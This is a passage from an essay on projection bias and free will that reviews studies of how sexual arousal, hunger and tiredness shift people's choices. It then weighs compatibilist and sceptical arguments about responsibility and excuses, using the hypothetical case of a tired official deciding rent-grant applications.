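Hunger after a normal working day is mild, and stronger needs matter more to Loewenstein's theory. *The Heat of the Moment* (Ariely and Loewenstein, 2006) describes an experiment in which heroin addicts receiving maintenance doses of a substitute drug were asked how much they would value an extra dose a week later. Those who had just received their dose valued the extra one about half as highly as those asked shortly before their dose. The addicts had long experience of craving, so experience does not seem to close the gap. This partly answers Ainslie, who argued that addicts ought to learn to take future cravings into account.

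In their own experiment, Ariely and Loewenstein studied sexual arousal in 35 male students at Berkeley, who answered questions on a laptop at home. In the aroused condition, the men masturbated while looking at erotic photographs and could answer only while they rated their arousal at 75 or more out of 100. Eleven men answered only when unaroused. The other 24 answered in both states, at least a day apart, and the main results compare each man's two sets of answers.

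The men answered every question on a scale from 0 (no) to 100 (yes). Across 20 questions about what they found attractive, arousal raised the average answer by about 17 points. Across five questions about morally dubious ways of getting someone to have sex, it raised their willingness by about 20 points. Answers to four questions about condoms shifted by about 18 points on average, towards not using one. Answers to four other questions, mostly about the risks of sex and who is responsible for birth control, showed no clear change. The men apparently knew the risks equally well in both states but gave them less weight when aroused.

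These shifts are very large, but they may not show a failure of foresight. A man who finds more things attractive when aroused may be reporting his feelings accurately both times he answers. Only the questions about what he would do in a future situation test prediction. Ariely and Loewenstein suspect that the answers men gave to those questions while aroused are closer to the truth, but they acknowledge that they cannot tell, because they did not observe what anyone did.

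Imhoff and Schmidt (2014), in *Sexual Disinhibition under Sexual Arousal*, raise another doubt, that the aroused men may have answered carelessly because they had to switch between photographs, an arousal scale and the questions. Random answers average about 50, and the average rose from 36 to 53 on the questions where arousal was supposed to raise the score. But carelessness can't be the whole explanation, because on several questions the answers started above 50 and rose further.

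Imhoff and Schmidt ran two laboratory experiments, with 84 and 86 students of both sexes. Participants listened to either erotic or neutral stories, then answered questions about sex, most of them from the 2006 study, and about other behaviour that people usually restrain because of what others might think. Aroused participants gave less restrained answers about sex. The effect was a Cohen's d of 0.94 for men and 0.51 for women in the first experiment, and 0.48 and 0.67 in the second. Their answers to the other questions did not reliably change, which fits Loewenstein's original claim that a need mainly affects choices about what would satisfy it.

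These figures leave out 35 people whom Imhoff and Schmidt removed because they had heard erotic stories without becoming aroused or had reported arousal after neutral ones. Removing them partly undoes the random assignment, because it leaves mostly easily aroused people in one group and mostly people who are hard to arouse in the other. These groups might answer questions about sex differently whatever they had just heard. With everyone included, the effect was still significant in the first experiment (p just under 0.05) but not in the second (p = 0.11). The test statistics correspond to a d of about 0.4 in each, so the experiments together still suggest a real effect, around half the size of the largest published figure.

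*Love on the Brain*, a thesis from Wellington, reports another attempt to repeat the 2006 study, with 91 men and women who watched explicit video clips or imagined romantic scenarios. Arousal again affected their answers about sex, but less than in Berkeley. Participants in both later studies were probably less aroused than the Berkeley men. In Imhoff and Schmidt's first experiment, the aroused group rated their arousal at 32 out of 100 on average, whereas the Berkeley men had to reach 75. The smaller effects could therefore mean either that the first result was exaggerated or that a state's influence grows with its strength, as Loewenstein proposed.

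### Arousal and money

Several researchers have reported that sexual images make men more impatient for money. Kim and Zauberman (2013), in *Can Victoria's Secret Change the Future?*, showed 116 male students photographs of either lingerie models or objects such as rocks and trees. The men then imagined receiving a $65 gift certificate and stated how much more they would want if they had to wait three months or a year for it. Those who saw the models asked for more (d of about 0.4).

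Kim and Zauberman think this happened because the wait seemed longer. The men adjusted the length of a line on a screen to show how long each delay felt, and those who had seen the models made the line longer. In another experiment, photographs of naked women also made future delays seem longer than photographs of female athletes did, but made no clear difference to how long a line looked. The evidence that the longer-seeming wait caused the impatience is weak, since the link between the two only approached significance (p = 0.08). If the explanation is right, a man would find it hard to notice the influence, because he would feel that three months is a long time, not that he was being greedy or impulsive.

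The result may not hold when the money is real. In *Arousal and Economic Decision Making*, Jahedi, Deck and Ariely (2016) gave 144 men 80 short tasks each and paid them for one task picked at random. Before each task, one group saw an explicit image and the other saw an everyday object. Offered one sum now or a different sum in a week, the aroused group chose the larger sum 63.7% of the time and the other group 62.5%. Arousal also made no clear difference to arithmetic, gambles over losses or the choice of a snack.

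It did make the men more willing to gamble for a gain, and they took the option with the higher average payoff 61% of the time instead of 51% (p = 0.058). They were also slightly worse at estimating a quantity after seeing an irrelevant number (p = 0.046). Neither result is strong, since one of seven measures could easily have reached significance by chance. A one-week delay may also be too short to reveal the impatience that Kim and Zauberman found over months.

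### Noticing an influence and correcting for it

People can notice that they are hungry without noticing that hunger is affecting their choices. The office workers in Amsterdam presumably knew when they wanted food, but may not have realised that this was affecting what they ordered for the following week. People can also misjudge the state itself. In the Wellington study, people's reports of their arousal did not match the physiological measurements.

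Ariely and Loewenstein treat the difference between aroused and unaroused answers as evidence that people have little insight into how arousal affects them. They argue that a man who knew how arousal was affecting his answers could have allowed for it. But an aroused man may know that he is less cautious than usual and see no reason to answer as he would when calm.

A better test of insight is whether people change their predictions after experiencing the other state. Twelve of the Berkeley men answered the questions unaroused, then aroused, then unaroused again. Their unaroused predictions were practically the same before and after (p = 0.76), even though they had answered differently while aroused. With only twelve men, the experiment could have missed a modest adjustment, and some of them may have repeated their first answers from memory.

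People can also overestimate the influence of their bodily state. When Häusser and colleagues asked people to guess how much hunger reduces generosity, the average guess was ten times the actual difference. Someone who trusted that guess and gave more when hungry to compensate would give too much, so correcting a bias requires knowing roughly how large it is as well as what causes it.

The projection-bias formula shows how much the size matters. The hungry woman who predicts that crisps will be worth 6 to her when she is full could work backwards to the true value:

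u(c, s) = (ũ − αu(c, s′)) / (1 − α)

If she knows that her bias is 0.5, she gets (6 − 5) / 0.5 = 2, the correct value. If she thinks it is 0.3, she gets (6 − 3) / 0.7, or about 4.3, and still orders the crisps instead of an apple worth 4. If she thinks it is 0.55, she gets (6 − 5.5) / 0.45, or about 1.1, and undervalues the crisps. Few people could estimate their own bias accurately enough to avoid these errors.

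Schwarz and Clore's telephone survey about rain and life satisfaction is the best-known evidence that people can correct for a feeling once someone points out its source, but it was too small to be conclusive. Loewenstein and colleagues describe a more practical kind of correction. People who are not on dialysis predict that their quality of life on it would be 0.39, on a scale from 0 (as bad as death) to 1 (perfect health), but dialysis patients rate theirs at 0.56. In later research on serious medical conditions, prompting healthy people to think about how they had adapted to changes brought their predictions closer to patients' own ratings. Adapting to an illness takes months, so it is uncertain whether a similar prompt would help someone who has skipped lunch.

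Ariely and Loewenstein doubt that people can rely on willpower once they are aroused, and recommend avoiding the situation or preparing for it. This takes foresight, because a teenager who is sure he will say no may see no point in carrying a condom. Planning may help even when people don't stick to their plans. Among the Amsterdam workers who were full when their snack arrived, about 30% of those who had ordered when full ended up with fruit, compared with about 17% of those who had ordered when hungry. But chance could easily produce a difference that large between groups of 50, and Read and van Leeuwen suggest the idea only as a topic for further research.

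### Bodily urges and belief in free will

Bodily states might also change how free people feel. Psychologists call the feeling of controlling one's own actions the "sense of agency". It is narrower than the feeling of choice, because a person can feel fully in control of her hand as it reaches for the crisps without feeling that she has decided to eat them for good reasons. Belief in free will differs from both because it is an opinion about what people can do, which need not match how any action feels.

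Ent and Baumeister (2014), in *Embodied free will beliefs*, propose that people believe less in free will when their bodies are hard to control. Jarrett (2014), in *People's belief in free will is lower when they need to urinate*, describes their three online surveys. In the first, 39 people with epilepsy or panic disorder believed less in people's free will in general than 35 healthy people did, though not less in their own. In the second, 81 people rated how much they needed to urinate, wanted sex, or felt tired or hungry. Those with stronger urges tended to believe less in their own free will, but hunger showed no such link. In the third, with 112 people, hunger was linked to weaker belief once the researchers excluded dieters. The researchers suggest that hunger pangs remind dieters that they are controlling themselves.

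The suggestion about dieters is reasonable, but Ent and Baumeister used it to explain a result that didn't fit their theory. The surveys also differ in which belief was affected. Illness was associated with less belief in other people's freedom, and bodily urges with less belief in one's own.

More importantly, nobody in these surveys was made tired or given a full bladder, so the link could have arisen in several ways. Jarrett points out that people who believe less in free will may pay more attention to their urges, or be readier to admit to them. Mood, personality or circumstances could also affect both answers. One typical item on the questionnaire was "I actively choose what to do from the options I have". A warehouse worker whose employer limits toilet breaks and sets her shifts at short notice might be tired, need the toilet and disagree with that statement because it is largely false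 in her case, not because her bodily state has changed her belief in free will.

Imaizumi and Tanno (2019), in *The Role of Physical Constraints and Self-Awareness in Free Will Belief*, report a similar link between physical constraints, such as chronic headache, and weaker belief in free will. They also found that people who believed more strongly in determinism tended to have an altered sense that their bodily experiences were their own, but not an altered sense of agency. Chronic headaches differ from a passing urge, and people who have them may also differ in sleep, mood and work.

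An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could give participants a litre of water to drink and toss a coin to decide who may use the toilet before filling in a questionnaire about how much control they feel they have over a simple task and what they believe about free will. If those who had to wait scored lower, either the urge or the waiting would be the cause. Researchers could find out which by adding a third group that waits just as long without drinking the water.

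## Whether dependence on bodily state counts against free choice

Tired people could feel less free without being less free, or lose control without noticing. Whether tiredness reduces someone's freedom depends on how it affects her choice. Suppose an official who decides applications for emergency rent grants refuses one at the end of a long day because a bank statement is missing. The rules allow her to phone the applicant and ask for it, and she often does when she is rested.

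Suppose also that she refuses 40 in 100 borderline applications when rested. If tiredness has a small effect (a Cohen's d of about 0.05, as estimated for the Swedish nurses), she refuses 42 when tired. If it has a large effect (a d of about 1), she refuses 80. This larger difference is close to the one in the original parole study, but well above the one in later records from the same boards.

### From a cause to a loss of control

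Sceptics about free choice can make three claims about this refusal: that tiredness was one of its causes, that tiredness influenced it without being a reason to refuse, and that the official lacked control over the refusal. Each claim could be true without the next, though people often treat them as one.

Hunger can be both a cause of ordering lunch and a good reason to order it. To show that tiredness was an improper influence on the official, a sceptic must therefore show that it was irrelevant to her decision as well as that it affected it. It was irrelevant to whether the applicant needed the money. The official might say that a phone call takes more effort at the end of the day, but she would hardly write on the form that she refused because she was tired. Doris would therefore count her tiredness as a defeater.

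An improper influence need not take away control either, just as a driver can still steer a car that pulls slightly to the left. To show that the official lacked control, a sceptic must add that tiredness removed or seriously weakened her ability to see why she should phone and to act on that reason. Doris's sceptical argument uses a different premise, that a person is not exercising agency if a defeater is among the causes of what she does.

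Sapolsky argues that people don't control their choices because those choices have causes. He assumes that a free choice would have to be independent of its causes, and he doesn't use the claim about improper influence. In his view, the tired official's refusal is unfree whether tiredness adds two refusals in a hundred or forty, and every approval the official gives after a good night's sleep is unfree too.

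### Does freedom require independence from causes?

The philosopher John Martin Fischer objects that Sapolsky never argues for this premise. In Fischer's view, Sapolsky's challenge to produce a neuron that acts independently of its past makes compatibilism false by definition. Compatibilists already accept that the activity of the official's neurons depends on their past, so more evidence of this doesn't count against compatibilism.

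Fischer also thinks Sapolsky should have said which kind of freedom he means. One kind is the freedom to do otherwise. If the past and the laws of nature determined that the official would refuse, it seems she could have approved only by changing the past or the laws, which nobody can do. The other kind depends on how the choice actually came about. Fischer thinks responsibility requires only the second kind, and that the official has it if her refusal came from her own capacity to respond to reasons, even if she could not have approved.

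An opponent could reply that the real source of the refusal still lay outside her. Sapolsky comes close to this when he says that the customer in the ice cream shop did not choose to be someone who would want chocolate. But this assumes that people control a choice only if they also controlled whatever inclined them towards it. Nobody could meet that condition, whether or not determinism is true, because everyone's history begins with things they did not choose. Sapolsky accepts that nobody is free in this sense, but a compatibilist can reply that ordinary control does not require this kind of freedom.

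In a passage Fischer quotes, Sapolsky replies to compatibilists by accusing many of them of "doing contortions to make an emotional stance seem like an intellectual one". Even if he is right about their motives, compatibilism could still be true.

Sapolsky also imagines a graduation ceremony where someone at the back is emptying the bins. If this person and one of the graduates had swapped genes, wombs and childhoods, he says, they would also have swapped places. Fischer replies that this only illustrates determinism and leaves open whether either of them acts freely in the life they actually have. Similarly, the official might have approved the application if she had had a more generous colleague's whole history, but that doesn't show whether she was able to weigh the reasons in front of her.

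Fischer also agrees with Alfred Mele that Sapolsky's standard for free will is "absurdly high", and says that Sapolsky simply dismisses this objection. Sapolsky does defend the standard elsewhere, arguing that a person would have to meet it to rise above their circumstances.

The official's case suggests that this is wrong. Everything she read in the application affected her decision through earlier activity in her brain. A decision independent of all earlier brain activity would be unaffected by her tiredness, but also by how much rent the applicant owed. If she rose above her tiredness, her decision would still have causes, but they would be the right ones, such as the rent arrears, and not the tiredness.

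Quillette's *Robert Sapolsky is Wrong* objects that we shouldn't look for free will in a single neuron, since people feel pain even though no single neuron does. This objection is weaker because Sapolsky's challenge also allows his opponents to point to a whole brain.

Kevin Mitchell, a neuroscientist and geneticist whom Fischer quotes, calls free will "an evolved biological function" that depends on many parts of the brain working properly. On this account, we should expect that a sleepless night can affect self-control. That doesn't mean people never choose freely, just as a sprained ankle doesn't mean people never walk.

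Sapolsky answers that nobody chose their capacity for self-control either. That is a good reason to be modest about one's own self-control, but people may still have a capacity they did not create. If Mitchell is right, the size of the effect matters, because a small effect would leave the official's control almost intact and a large one might not.

### Having a capacity and using it

In *Responsibility and Situationism* (2022), the philosopher Brandon Warmke asks why irrelevant influences should threaten responsibility. He considers determinism, manipulation and luck as explanations, but concludes that these influences are best understood as a threat to reasons-responsiveness, the capacity to recognise reasons and act on them. People can have this capacity to different degrees. For example, someone who washes her hands compulsively might stop if a gunman threatened her, so she responds to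 some reasons, but probably not to enough to be responsible for the washing.

Tiredness could interfere with the official's decision at several points. She might overlook a note saying that the bank has closed the applicant's account. She might read the note but not see it as a reason to be flexible, or see the reason and still not pick up the phone. Warmke argues that someone can fail to notice a fact without any loss of reasons-responsiveness. If a metal screen hid an injured man from a passer-by, she would have an excuse for not helping, but her capacity to respond to reasons would be intact. The comparison is less convincing when the obstacle is the official's own failing attention, and Warmke allows that the ability to notice things might be part of that capacity.

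In *Situationism, Responsibility, and Fair Opportunity*, David Brink answers the sceptic by distinguishing between having a capacity and using it. A golfer may miss a putt he could have made, and a dieter may eat a dessert he could have refused. Brink thinks responsibility depends on whether people have the capacity, while irrelevant influences usually affect how they use it.

This is called the modal reply because it appeals to what a person would do in other possible circumstances. To judge whether the official could have phoned, we might ask what she would have done if a colleague had asked her to explain the refusal, or if the applicant had mentioned a sick child. Brink says the changes should be modest. We can't show that a golfer could have made a putt by saying he would have made it if he had first become as good as Tiger Woods. The person must also succeed regularly, since bad golfers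 sometimes make a putt by luck.

Brink finds support in Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which volunteers believed they were giving someone increasingly severe electric shocks. In the original version, 62.5% obeyed the experimenter up to the maximum. That fell to 30% when volunteers had to place the victim's hand on a metal plate, and to 20% when the experimenter left the room and gave instructions remotely. When volunteers chose the level themselves, 95% refused to go beyond the point where the victim protested. Each version used different people, but unless the original volunteers were unusual, most of those who obeyed could probably have refused.

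The closest evidence on tiredness comes from the Paris experiment, where people stayed accurate at paid tasks even as they became less patient in other choices. They seem to have kept the capacity for control but used it less.

The next table applies the modal test to the official, using invented approval rates for three kinds of application. It assumes that tiredness divides the odds of approval by the same number for all three kinds, about 1.1 for the small effect and 6 for the large one.

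| Application | Rested | Tired, small effect | Tired, large effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline | 60% | 58% | 20% |
| Strong | 95% | 95% | 76% |
| Overwhelming | 99% | 99% | 94% |

If the effect is small, being tired hardly changes her decisions. If it is large, she turns down two-thirds of the borderline applications she would have approved when rested, but she still approves most of the strong ones. She can still respond to reasons when tired, but they have to be stronger.

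Shepherd doubts that such tests show as much as Brink thinks. The people who behave well in the experiments may have a better capacity than the others. Shepherd and the Olympic champion Janica Kostelic can both ski down steep hills, but Kostelic can do it on ice and under pressure. Even Warmke, who defends the modal reply, admits that it is hard to tell a damaged capacity from an intact one that someone keeps failing to use. He thinks that if irrelevant influences caused enough failures, it would become difficult to believe that the capacity was intact. The official's borderline decisions under the large effect may be such a case.

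### How pessimistic to be

McKenna and Warmke (2017), in *Does Situationism Threaten Free Will and Moral Responsibility?*, call their position pessimistic realism. They are realists because they think normal adults generally remain free and responsible, but pessimistic because trivial things can distract people from good reasons or slightly narrow the range of reasons they can respond to.

How pessimistic we should be depends on how large these effects are. Warmke discusses a 1972 experiment on mood in which 16 of 18 people who had just found a coin in a phone booth helped a stranger pick up dropped papers, compared with only one of 24 who had found nothing. Those figures correspond to a d of about 2.9, even larger than the parole effect that Lakens thought impossible. Warmke notes that the experiment was small and had replication problems, but considers the wider research on situations sound.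 The better-supported effects of mood, however, are nearer 0.3 or less. This is a reason to be much less pessimistic about ordinary moods, though perhaps not about severe sleep loss.

In *Situationism and Moral Responsibility*, Vargas (2013) goes further than the pessimistic realists. He argues that we can largely answer the threat from psychology, but only by giving up some familiar assumptions about responsible agency. In a passage quoted by Shepherd, he says that people can recognise many moral considerations in some circumstances and few or none in others. If this sensitivity falls below a minimum, a person is not a responsible agent in those circumstances, even if she is one in others.

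On this view, it doesn't matter that the official would have phoned if she had been rested. We have to hold her tiredness fixed and see how she responds to different reasons, as the table does. With the small effect, she clearly passes. With the large effect, whether she passes depends on where the minimum lies. She might respond well enough to a sick child but not to a missing bank statement.

Any version of the modal test needs a rule about which facts to hold fixed. If we can imagine the official rested, she passes too easily, but if we hold everything fixed, she can only do what she actually did. Carolina Sartorio, whose objection Warmke discusses, argues that theories of reasons-responsiveness are poorly supported without a principled rule. *Beyond the Moral Influence Theory?* makes a related objection to Vargas's test, that we can fill in its details only after settling the questions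 it was supposed to answer.

Sartorio prefers to look only at what actually happened. The question would then be which reasons the official was sensitive to when she refused, whatever she might have done on another day. This avoids choosing among imaginary cases, but it is hard to apply because even the official may not know which reasons moved her, and nobody else may know either.

### Small influences that cancel out

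The official is subject to other irrelevant influences besides tiredness. She may be cheerful because of the sunshine or annoyed by her last caller. If some influences push her towards approval and others towards refusal, they may largely cancel out.

Suppose twenty unrelated influences each shift her decisions by a d of 0.1. If they all pushed towards refusal, the total shift would be 2. If each were equally likely to push either way, the typical shift would be 0.1 × √20, or about 0.45. A shift of that size would raise her refusals from 40 in 100 to nearly 60, or lower them to under 25. Cancelling would therefore remove most of the combined effect, but the rest could still matter. Nobody knows how many such influences there usually are, or whether they are independent.

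The first premise of the argument from defeaters looks too strong when influences cancel out completely. If the official is tired and cheerful and decides exactly as she would have if she were neither, both defeaters were among the causes of her decision, but together they made no difference to it, and it would be odd to say that they took away her agency. A more plausible premise is that a defeater matters only if the person would have decided differently without it.

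Doris could accept this change, because his argument depends on our being unable to tell which decisions a defeater has altered. With the small effect, tiredness raises the number of refusals from 40 to 42, so at least one refusal in 21 would have been an approval if the official had been rested. With the large effect, the share is at least half. The true shares could be higher, because tiredness may also turn some refusals into approvals, and these would cancel out some of the added refusals in the average.

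Whether one in 21 is too many depends on how confident we must be before we blame someone. Doris makes the comparison with an execution, and if blame requires that much confidence, a 5% chance of a mistake is far too high. But the official faces at most a reprimand, which surely requires less. The small effect supports scepticism only if even mild blame needs very strong evidence. The large effect would cast doubt on even a mild reprimand, if a defeater really does take away agency.

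Ward and Machery (2018), in *"Defeaters" Don't Matter*, deny this and argue that people can exercise agency even when a defeater is present. Brink likewise says that people need not understand what influenced them, as long as they had the capacity to act otherwise. Doris could reply that we are seldom sure they had that capacity either. Warmke concedes that it may be humanly impossible to know the state of a person's capacities in an actual case.

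Doris (2018) replies to his commentators in *Collaborating agents* and insists that some of them take the sceptical challenge too lightly. He considers whether differences between individuals, or the fact that people often act effectively, might weaken it. But his main answer to the sceptic is still that a person exercises agency when her actions express her values. If the official has long resented applicants with untidy paperwork, her refusal may express her values even though she was tired, but it may not if she prides herself on chasing missing documents.

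This answer helps less if she meant to phone and forgot. Murray, in *Why Value Values?*, objects that Doris's account has trouble explaining why people are responsible for mistakes and forgetfulness, which need not express anything they value. Doris also thinks that agency depends partly on other people. According to Vargas (2018), in *Reflectivism, Skepticism, and Values*, Doris treats individual agency as the result of social and collaborative practices more than of accurate reflection. A colleague who checks the official's refusals the next morning might therefore help her act on her values more reliably than introspection at the end of the day.

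### When a bodily state lessens blame

Sapolsky points out that people stopped blaming those with epilepsy and schizophrenia as they learned what causes these conditions. He expects the same to happen with other behaviour. Fischer calls this a hasty generalisation. He thinks such conditions excuse people because their causes interfere with practical reasoning, and the causes of most behaviour do not. But he accepts that learning about a person's circumstances should often make us blame her less.

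Brink explains such excuses by asking whether a person had a fair opportunity to avoid doing wrong. A fair opportunity requires that she could recognise and act on reasons, and that no threat or pressure left her without a reasonable alternative. Since these capacities come in degrees, so do excuses. Brink suggests that we should hold a person responsible only if she has substantial capacity, and excuse her only if that capacity is significantly impaired.

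Missing lunch rarely comes close to significantly impairing someone, since people who have fasted think about as well as usual. But losing sleep weakens people's ability to hold back an action, so exhaustion is a better excuse than hunger, especially for a slip or a hasty reaction.

Brink lists exhaustion and lack of sleep among the pressures on soldiers in battle, along with noise, fear of defying orders, the deaths of comrades and the need to decide instantly. He thinks that when most of these are present, they may fully or partly excuse some wrongdoing. A soldier might be excused for mistaking a civilian for a combatant, but not for torturing a prisoner, which is so obviously wrong that even a badly impaired person can recognise it. Exhaustion might similarly excuse the official for overlooking a note in the file, but not for demanding a bribe.

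It also matters how she came to be tired and what she could have done about it. Under the American Model Penal Code, which Brink cites, threats do not excuse people who were responsible for getting into the situation. By the same principle, the official would have a better excuse if her employer had made her work a double shift than if she had stayed up watching films. If she knew she was tired and could have left the file until morning, she had an opportunity to avoid the mistake, even if she was no longer thinking clearly when she made it.

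Warmke imagines someone secretly giving him a drug that makes him less attentive to others for half an hour. He would still have his usual capacities in an ordinary sense, but it seems he might have an excuse, perhaps because he could not have known to be more careful. Most people know when they have missed lunch, but the Amsterdam snack experiment suggests they may not know how hunger affects their choices.

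Extreme hunger can excuse in a different way. A starving person who steals bread may be thinking clearly, and her hunger is an excellent reason to want the bread. Her excuse is that her alternatives were terrible. Brink gives Aristotle's example of a captain who throws cargo overboard to save his ship in a storm, and suggests that hard choices imposed by nature can excuse people much as threats do. Someone who has only missed a meal doesn't have this excuse, because she can usually wait for the next one.

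An excuse can also affect what we can infer about a person from an action. Gunnemyr and Touborg describe an approach, based on P. F. Strawson's work, in which blame responds to the good will, ill will or lack of concern people show towards others. If tiredness has a small effect, we can infer almost as much about the official's concern for the applicant from her refusal as we could if she were rested. If the effect is large, we can infer much less, because she would have approved at least half of the applicants she refused if she had been rested. Those applicants would have good reason to ask for a review even if nobody blamed the official.
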